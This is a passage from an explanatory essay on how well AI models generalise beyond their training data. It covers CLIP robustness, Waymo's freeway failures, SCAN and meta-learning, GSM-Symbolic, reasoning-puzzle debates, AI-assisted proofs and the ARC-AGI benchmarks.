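| ImageNet-A | Photographs that defeat a standard classifier | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because the test's creators chose photographs that a network much like ResNet-101 had got wrong. On ImageNet-V2, the straight line that Recht and colleagues found predicts 64.4% accuracy (1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2) for any network that scores 76.2% on the original ImageNet test. ResNet-101 is almost exactly on the line and CLIP is nearly six points above it. Researchers call the distance above the line "effective robustness". *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the same term for accuracy under the new conditions divided by accuracy under the old ones. By that measure, CLIP kept 79% of its accuracy on sketches and ResNet-101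 kept 33%.

Any of several differences between CLIP and earlier classifiers could explain its greater robustness. Fang and colleagues tested the main candidates in 2022: the amount and variety of training data, the captions used in training, the text descriptions used in testing, and the new loss function. In one experiment, they found the original Flickr captions for several hundred thousand ImageNet pictures and trained CLIP-style models on the pictures and captions. These models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training data was the main cause, and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

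CLIP may do well on these tests because it generalises, or because it saw similar pictures in training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues investigated this by training models on filtered versions of a public collection of captioned web pictures. In 2023 they removed the pictures most similar to those in the tests, leaving a set no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet's training set is. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall. In 2024 they removed whole styles. Models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions, and the researchers concluded that a significant part of CLIP's apparent robustness came from having seen these styles in training.

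The two results suggest that CLIP needs drawings in its training data, but they don't have to be much like the ones in the test. So most of its advantage on changes of style comes from a wider training distribution, and Chollet would call its performance there local generalisation. The evidence is less clear for ObjectNet. Its pictures are natural photographs, so removing drawings from the training data doesn't test whether CLIP had already seen chairs lying on their sides.

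### Vision models in 2026

A network's design may matter as well as variety. *CLIMP* (2026) replaced the transformers in CLIP with Mamba, another type of network, and raised the average score on five ImageNet variants to 35.2%, two points above the best transformer in the comparison. It argues that design can matter more than the amount of data, but the average gain is small compared with the differences in the table above.

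The problem persists in newer models. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on pictures with everyday edits, such as compression or a change in brightness. The edits changed the models' embeddings enough that the researchers judged the models generally not robust, and they also reduced classification accuracy. On *OODBench* (2026), every image-and-language model tested scored significantly lower on the hard unusual pictures than on ordinary ones, though some of the drop is by design because a scoring model helped select those pictures. Both studies predate the leading models of late 2026.

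Robot-control models can learn shortcuts too. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) tested such models in simulated scenes that looked different from those in training. Its method completed 69.1% of the tasks, 11.4 percentage points more than the best existing model. Augmenting the training images alone gave lower scores than the full method on all four kinds of change. This result is more favourable to special training methods than DomainBed's, though the best existing model still scored higher when only the background or the lighting changed.

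### Driverless cars on freeways

To prepare for unusual conditions, Waymo practised rare events on test tracks and trained its software on thousands of synthetic scenarios before opening driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025). Its engineers knew that construction work and police activity can be different on freeways, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

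The cars later failed in both situations. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, because the software had failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Freeway rides resumed in July. On 5 November three cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway rides in every other market too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction incident caused no injuries or collisions.

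*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports both the ban and Waymo's own count that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Both can be true because the 82% is an average over all the driving, most of it in ordinary conditions. An average can hide poor performance in less common conditions, as the average accuracy of 97.3% did for waterbirds on land.

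Failures seem to be rare even around construction. In May Waymo said that its cars safely passed construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). Its recall report in June described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. The two figures cover different roads, so we can't calculate an exact failure rate from them. But the cars kept entering closed work zones after a recall meant to prevent it, possibly because cones, signs and lane layouts vary so much that a software fix for some work zones doesn't work for others.

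## Known parts in new combinations: commands, school sums and proofs

Many new situations combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways, and people usually cope well with them. Every closed work zone on a road, for example, arranges the usual cones, signs and barriers differently. Someone who knows the word "twice" and learns a made-up verb, "to dax", can dax twice without a further lesson. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. In 1988 the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack it and are therefore poor models of the mind.

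### Following simple commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested this claim with SCAN, an artificial language of commands. It has 13 words and six actions, such as JUMP and LTURN (turn left). Here are four commands with their correct translations:

```
jump left = LTURN JUMP
jump opposite left = LTURN LTURN JUMP
turn left twice = LTURN LTURN
jump opposite left after turn left twice = LTURN LTURN LTURN LTURN JUMP
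```

The grammar allows 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks with 180 different designs to read a command and then produce the actions one at a time. When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy.

The networks did far worse when the test commands differed from the training commands in a systematic way:

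- The length split trains on every command that needs up to 22 actions and tests on those that need 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right, and the design that did best overall got 13.8%, almost entirely on the shortest test sequences. Telling the best network how many actions to produce raised its score to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point was only part of the problem.
- The "jump" split shows the network "jump" by itself and the other verbs in all their combinations. It then tests commands such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% right, and the design that did best overall got 0.08%.

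The networks scored 90.3% on the same test with "turn left" in place of "jump". Left turns also occur in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had plenty of evidence about how to use them.

Two rules for "jump" fit the training data equally well. It could be a verb like "walk", or a complete command that combines with nothing. Marcus's networks, which could not copy odd numbers after training on even ones, faced the same kind of ambiguity. A person would take "jump" for a verb, partly because English has already taught them that jumping is an action like walking. Lake and Baroni accepted that a network might lack evidence for this, so they added combined "jump" commands to the training set. With eight of them, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it rose to 88.4%. The networks could learn the pattern only gradually and from many examples, whereas a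 person who had grasped the rule would need none.

A high score on SCAN would not prove strong generalisation either. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply to the SCAN paper, argued that the benchmark does not necessarily test for it.

### Practising on a stream of grammars

Six years later the same two researchers largely solved the "jump" problem with an ordinary transformer. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, called their method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). It applies meta-learning to invented languages, with a new one in each episode, or small learning problem:

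1. A program makes up a grammar at random. Some nonsense words stand for a coloured circle, and others are functions that repeat or rearrange circles.
2. The network receives 14 example instructions with their translations, and a new instruction to translate. It never receives the rules.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring its answer closer to the target.
4. The next episode uses another grammar. Training covers 100,000 episodes.

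Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the network has to work out an unfamiliar grammar from examples alone. In the grammar used for the main test, "wif" means green, "dax" means red and "lug" means blue. The function "blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. The function "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green.

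Twenty-five people learned this language from the same examples and gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. The network, with only 1.4 million weights, did so 82.4% of the time. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The network's figures come from the most systematic of ten trained networks, with answers sampled according to the probabilities it gave them. When it always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes.

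The network's similarity to people arose partly because Lake and Baroni had mixed typical human errors into the training answers, at about the rate at which people made them. The perfect score is better evidence of what the network had learned.

For SCAN, they shuffled the meanings of the words between episodes. The table gives the percentage of commands translated correctly.

| SCAN test | Best recurrent network, 2017 | Transformer, ordinary training | Transformer, MLC |
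|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | 99.8 | 100 | 99.98 |
| Combinations with "jump" | 1.2 | 0.7 | 99.8 |
| Longer action sequences | 20.8 | – | 0 |

MLC failed completely on the length split. It also failed on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a test in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the test items are new. They had not tried it on the full complexity of natural language or on images, and they did not claim that children learn from thousands of invented grammars. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* later reported similar success with combinations of colours and animals, again after meta-learning on related tasks.

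A critic can object that MLC trains a network on exactly the skill that the test measures. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about what networks can do at all, and a standard transformer with no built-in rules is a counterexample to its strong form.

### School sums with altered details

Researchers can easily tell which SCAN commands are new to a network because they control all its training data. But language models train on so much text that it may include a test question or one very like it. This is a particular worry with GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 grade-school maths problems.

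Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of these problems into templates. They generated 50 versions from each template, with different names and numbers but the same reasoning. They also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and versions with an added remark that does not affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models they tested.

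| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | One irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The remark about size is irrelevant and the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models turn such remarks into calculations because similar remarks usually matter in their training data. They hypothesised that the models imitate reasoning steps from training and cannot reason logically.

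The drops for new names and numbers only weakly support this. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, May 2026) retested 20 of the open models. A model that struggles with one of the 50 versions of a question will probably struggle with the others too, so the versions are not independent trials. Once the analysis allowed for this, only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which explained half of the remaining cases. Difficulty with large-number arithmetic is a real weakness, but a different one from copying remembered solutions.

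Długosz and colleagues did not retest the effect of adding irrelevant remarks, which lowered accuracy by far too much for chance to explain. Those results are now two years old, though, and even then o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost much less accuracy than the smaller models. It lost almost none when the problems gained two relevant conditions. The original results table also has no human scores, and some of the remarks could mislead a person in a hurry.

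### Long puzzles and "The Illusion of Thinking"

A second paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that can be made longer without changing their rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

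Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium length, but the accuracy of both fell to almost nothing beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the five-disk puzzles but failed at eight disks. Near the point of failure, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Including the full solution method in the prompt made no real difference, so at least part of the difficulty was in carrying out the steps.

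Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests:

- At about ten tokens a move, a solution for more than 12 or 13 disks would not fit within the 64,000 tokens allowed. Some models also cut long lists short deliberately, and one wrote that it was stopping to keep the answer from getting too long.
- In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, yet the models scored zero for not finding one.
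- When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk tower, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. The number of trials was small.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the disputed puzzle sizes in a revised version and defended the rest. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the models typically made their first wrong move at around move 40, far short of any length limit. Abbreviating the answer would not explain an illegal move either. Their best example is River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not solve it, though it could produce about 100 correct moves for a ten-disk tower. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, and therefore in the models' training data.

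The program for the tower does not settle the question. It shows that the models had the method, but the method is in many textbooks, so they could have written it down without generalising.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) found the same pattern in somewhat newer models. It tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small puzzles, then dropped abruptly as they grew, often by more than 50%. The models broke rules or lost track of the position, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. There appears to be no similar published test of the leading models of late 2026.

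Utsho and colleagues expected real reasoning to get worse gradually as puzzles grow, and took a sudden collapse as a sign of pattern matching. But their own formula for the tower shows why the collapse proves little. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes L moves without an error with probability pᴸ. For p = 0.99 this gives:

- 73% for five disks (31 moves)
- 8% for eight disks (255 moves)
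- 0.003% for ten disks (1,023 moves)

A steady, low error rate therefore looks like a sudden loss of ability. But it cannot explain the failures at River Crossing, because a model with the same error rate would complete 11 moves 90% of the time. In its version of the tower, *LEAD* (2026) makes the model write down the position after every move, so that researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a good move carried out wrongly.

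### Proofs that nobody had found

All these puzzles have known solutions, but the solution to an open problem in mathematics cannot be in a model's training data. The proofs of 2026 are therefore the strongest evidence that models can generalise beyond that data.

The most famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function whose zeros, the inputs at which it equals 0, are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He proposed that all the zeros lie on one line, apart from a simple series at the negative even numbers. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had worked out with the company's model Claude in about six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every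 logical step. The next day two Lean organisations certified both the proof and the statement it proves, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, Alpöge wrote, "far outpaced" him. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, for one of these steps, Claude suggested setting the length of a long chain of transformations called theta lifts to the square root of X, a quantity in the argument. Alpöge has not yet mastered all the mathematics that Claude used.

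It will take time to find out how original the proof is. In October, an OpenAI model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the earlier proof was full of ideas that people had toyed with but never managed to put together. Combining them was compositional generalisation on a grand scale. His first impression was that the proof of the full hypothesis used completely different ideas.

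### Why matrices cannot be multiplied faster

More is known about how a second proof works. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ operations by the textbook method. Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. The answer contains n² numbers, so no method can have an exponent below 2, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November it published a proof, also by an internal model, that no method can do better.

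A faster method only has to work, but a proof that none exists has to rule out every method, including those that nobody has thought of. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, and the Russian report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) outline how the model did this:

1. It turned to a problem that seems to have nothing to do with matrices, checking whether any item in a list occurs twice. A network of simple operations can do this by sorting the list and comparing neighbours.
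2. It assumed, for the sake of argument, that matrices could be multiplied with an exponent below 9/4.
3. It showed that this would make it possible to compress many such networks, each with its own list, into one much smaller network.
4. The compressed network would be smaller than any network that can do the job. The assumption must therefore be false.

The result is that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000, this lower bound is 500 million operations. The answer contains 100 million numbers, and the textbook method uses a trillion multiplications.

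The last step of the proof needs a minimum size for networks that check lists. Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that the proof contains a new result of this kind, which OpenAI had not announced. For general circuits of logic gates, earlier minimums for comparable problems grew only in proportion to the length of the list, but the new one grows faster. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Williams called the problem almost a black hole for research since the early 1970s. The model therefore had to link two distant problems and also make progress on one of them that people had failed to make for fifty years.

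### Generalisation or search?

These proofs are hard to reconcile with the view that models only repeat reasoning steps from their training data. The individual steps may well be familiar, but the value of a proof lies in choosing and connecting them, and nobody had connected them this way before. The Riemann proof is also far longer than any solution in the puzzle tests.

A sceptic can reply that mathematics gives models two advantages that most fields lack. One is automatic checking. Lean rejects every argument that doesn't follow, even if a model proposes thousands of them. Checking also prevents a single mistake from ruining a long task. A model that gets 99% of its moves right has an 8% chance of completing a 255-move puzzle unaided. If a checker catches each mistake and lets the model try that move again, the model will finish after about 258 attempted moves on average. Checkers can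 also score practice attempts during reinforcement learning, so developers can train models on more mathematics than they could easily match in a field such as legal advice.

The other advantage is large-scale search, since a company can run many attempts at once and keep whichever one passes. But checking and computing power are not enough by themselves. If every step of a proof offered only ten plausible choices, there would be 10²⁰ possible 20-step proofs, far too many to try. A model has to pick promising steps in a problem that nobody has solved, which is a form of generalisation. Some results also don't need an enormous search. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A different model, GPT-5.5 Pro, later reproduced the result by itself in eight attempts, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI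 susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*.

The sceptic's reply is stronger when applied to other fields. MLC handled new grammars because it had practised on many others, and it failed on tests that required something it had not practised. Similarly, a theorem can be new even though models have had a lot of practice at proving theorems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. There is no equivalent of Lean for checking a wedding plan, and many of the plan's mistakes are discovered only on the day.

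## Unfamiliar puzzles and games: the ARC-AGI tests

A model that proves a new theorem has usually practised on many others. Chollet wanted a test on which such practice would be useless. In 2019, along with his proposal to define intelligence as efficient learning, he published a collection of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Two harder versions followed in 2025 and 2026, and the best AI systems now score above 90% on all three.

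### Skill divided by what it cost

Chollet turned his definition of intelligence into a formula that divides skill by the prior knowledge and experience behind it. In simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)].

Generalisation difficulty is large when the test situations differ greatly from the training ones. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, each starting with 1 unit of prior knowledge, but one needs 1 unit of experience and the other 9. With the other terms set to 1, the first scores 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the second 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so by this measure the first is five times as intelligent on that task.

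Chollet defined these quantities in terms of the length of the shortest program that can do a task. No general method can find the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the formula exactly. He designed his puzzles to hold the quantities steady instead. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the fact that objects persist and can collide. Everyone sees the same few examples for each puzzle, and every puzzle has its own rule.

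Here is a small puzzle of this kind. Letters stand for coloured cells and dots for black ones.

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test

R R . . .          R . . G G          Y . B B .
R . . B .          . . . . G          Y . B B .
. . . B .          . . . . G          . . . . R
. . . . .          . . . . .          . . . . .

becomes            becomes            becomes

. . . . .          . . . . .          ?
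. . . . .          . . . G G
R R . . .          . . . . G
R . . . .          . . . . G
```

In the first example, the blue shape disappears and the red one falls to the bottom. The rule could be to keep the red shape, the shape on the left or the largest shape. In the second example, a small red shape on the left disappears, which rules out the first two rules. The largest shape in the test is the blue square, so the answer is a grid with the blue square in the bottom two rows and nothing else. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

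### ARC-AGI-1: search, practice and long reasoning

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, used program search to solve about 20% of the hidden puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the tests' current organiser, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. In program search, the programmer writes a library of simple operations, such as "keep the largest shape" and "drop everything to the bottom". The computer tries them in every combination and keeps the programs that turn each example input into the right output. The puzzle above needs only two steps. With 100 operations there are 10,000 two-step programs but ten billion five-step ones, so the method soon becomes too slow as puzzles need more steps.

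Deep learning overtook it in 2024 with test-time training, which reached 53.5% on the hidden puzzles. This method trains a model separately on each new puzzle while the test is under way. For a puzzle with three example pairs, a typical procedure is:

1. Before the test, the developers train a language model on many other grid puzzles, written out as text.
2. When the new puzzle arrives, the program sets one example pair aside and treats it as the test, with the other two pairs as its examples. Doing this with each pair in turn gives three practice puzzles with known answers.
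3. It makes further copies by rotating and mirroring the grids, which gives eight versions of each practice puzzle, or 24 in all. Swapping colours gives many more.
4. Gradient descent briefly trains the model on these copies.
5. The updated model answers the real test in several rotated versions. The program turns the answers back and chooses the one that comes up most consistently.
6. The weights return to their earlier values before the next puzzle.

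In a rotated copy, shapes may fall sideways, but they do so in every pair, so the practice puzzle still has a consistent rule. As in MAML, the model takes a few training steps on a new task before it answers. Discarding the resulting changes avoids catastrophic forgetting, but the model also keeps nothing it learned.

Ordinary language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet wrote that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's new reasoning model, o3, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles, but Chollet still saw in it an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown. He later stressed that ARC-AGI-1 was so simple that passing it revealed little about how close a system came to human intelligence.

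### ARC-AGI-2

The second version, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but requires the solver to apply several rules or work through several steps. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, gives the average human score as 60%, although at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. In April 2025, o3 scored 3% at medium reasoning effort. At high effort, it failed to respond or ran out of time on most puzzles.

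A team from the chipmaker NVIDIA won that year's competition with 24%. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on artificial puzzles, then used test-time training. *ARC Prize 2025* reports a cost of only $0.20 a puzzle.

Commercial models reached 40–50% by December 2025. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes how the company Poetiq combined one such model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with program search. GPT-5.2 wrote a program for each puzzle, and Poetiq's software ran it, checked it and fixed errors. The 2020 search had to try combinations blindly, whereas a language model can start with plausible programs. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* notes that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

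Results announced on 4 December 2026 show that much smaller operations can now do as well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four competition teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, and that Yi-Chia Chen's system came first with 91.25%. No one had won an ARC-AGI grand prize before, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). ARC Prize required entrants to publish their code and allowed no internet access during the test, so they could not use GPT or Claude.

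### Practising on puzzles of the same kind

Hidden puzzles prevent a system from memorising answers, but its developers can still train it on a vast number of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developers train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle may closely resemble several that the model has already solved.

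The Foundation believes this has happened with both grid tests, whether by accident or by design. As evidence, it cites a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. This suggests that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI material, though the public puzzles had been on the web for years. It doesn't show how much that material raised the score.

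In an interview that funkervogt copied into *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet said he believed OpenAI had spent tens of millions of dollars on computing to train models for ARC-AGI-2. He called this "preemptive brute forcing". By his formula, such practice adds to a model's experience and makes the test more like its training, so the same score indicates less intelligence. But a model trained this way still has to work out a rule it has not seen, much like the MLC network, which learned unfamiliar grammars after practising on 100,000 others.

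Small models provide clearer evidence that a high score doesn't require broad intelligence. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights, less than a two-thousandth as many as GPT-3. Its designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the model and trained it only on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. CompressARC, a prize-winning entry from 2025, had no pretraining. ARC Prize describes it as a network trained on a single puzzle that looks for the shortest description of that puzzle.

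| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Program search, 2020 | About 20% | – |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 5% | – |
| Test-time training, 2024 | 53.5% | – |
| OpenAI's o3, December 2024 | 75.7–87.5% | – |
| OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | – | 3% |
| CompressARC, 2025 | 20–34% | About 4% |
| NVIDIA's team, 2025 | – | 24% |
| Cognizant's small model, 2026 | About 76% | About 17% |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% |
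| Yi-Chia Chen's system, 2026 | – | 91.25% |

These systems faced different sets of puzzles, some public and some hidden, so small differences between their scores mean little. But Cognizant's model roughly matched the lower of o3's two scores, and it can only solve grid puzzles. Chollet's definition accounts for such narrow ability because it averages over a range of tasks. CompressARC learns from extremely little data, so it would score well by his formula if that range contained only grid puzzles, but very badly if it also included reading or cooking.

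### Games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to copy a pattern in the corner.

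The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The Foundation kept 110 of the games hidden and designed them to differ from the 25 public ones, because AI systems had been trained on similar puzzles.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of the ten completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

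The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, then

level score = (h/a)².

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. In practice the Foundation stops a run at five times the baseline, so this attempt would end after 50 actions. Reasoning before a move doesn't count as an action. A player that beats the baseline can earn a small bonus, but this can't make up for unfinished levels.

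Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth up to 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. Suppose a model finishes the first three levels, taking the human number of actions on the first, twice as many on the second and four times as many on the third. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625)/15, or about 11%, although it completed 60% of the levels.

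At launch the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. By April the Foundation had switched to the middle player among those who finished the level, which is easier to match. The change made little difference to the first results, because every leading model scored below 1% with either baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest in the April version, at 0.5%.

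### How models misread the games

A close look at failed games showed that the models often noticed the right things. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation examined 160 recorded games and the reasoning behind each move. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the hidden games and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. AI tools did the first round of analysis, and people then checked the findings. They found three common mistakes:

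- The models saw what an action did but did not work out what it was for. In cd82, Opus knew by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key dip it in paint. It never combined the two to copy the pattern.
- They mistook the game for one they knew. GPT-5.5 took one game for Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply.
- They won a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing, wrongly, that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, and Opus never recovered.

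When they failed, Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 tended to consider more theories, sometimes including the right one, without committing to any. Familiar games misled both models much as grass misled a network trained to recognise cows, except that Opus and GPT-5.5 had to choose an explanation during the test.

### From under 1% to 100%

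Scores then rose quickly. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Opus 5 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, scored 62.7% on the standard test and 99.9% on another version of it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two versions use the same model and the same games but different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what input the model receives, what actions it can take and what information is kept between steps.

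| Model | Standard harness | Harness that retains reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The 38.3% for Sol is OpenAI's own measurement. The figures for Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 come from Faisal.

A game can take hundreds of moves, and a reasoning model may write out a lot of working before each one. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the working, in a form that outsiders can't read. When the record grows too long, the Provider Adapter compresses it instead of cutting off the beginning.

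Suppose a model works out on move 12 that a key turns the bucket, but leaves this out of its notes. With the Provider Adapter, it can still use the finding on move 40. With the standard harness, it may have to use extra actions to rediscover what the key does. Squaring then enlarges the difference. A model that completed every level with only 26% more actions than the baseline would score (1/1.26)², or about 63%, close to Astra's result. Astra may have lost some of its points on levels it did not finish.

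Results at different settings suggest that memory was the main limit. With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every effort level from medium up, and 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In games that Astra solved with both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

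### Does remembering count as help?

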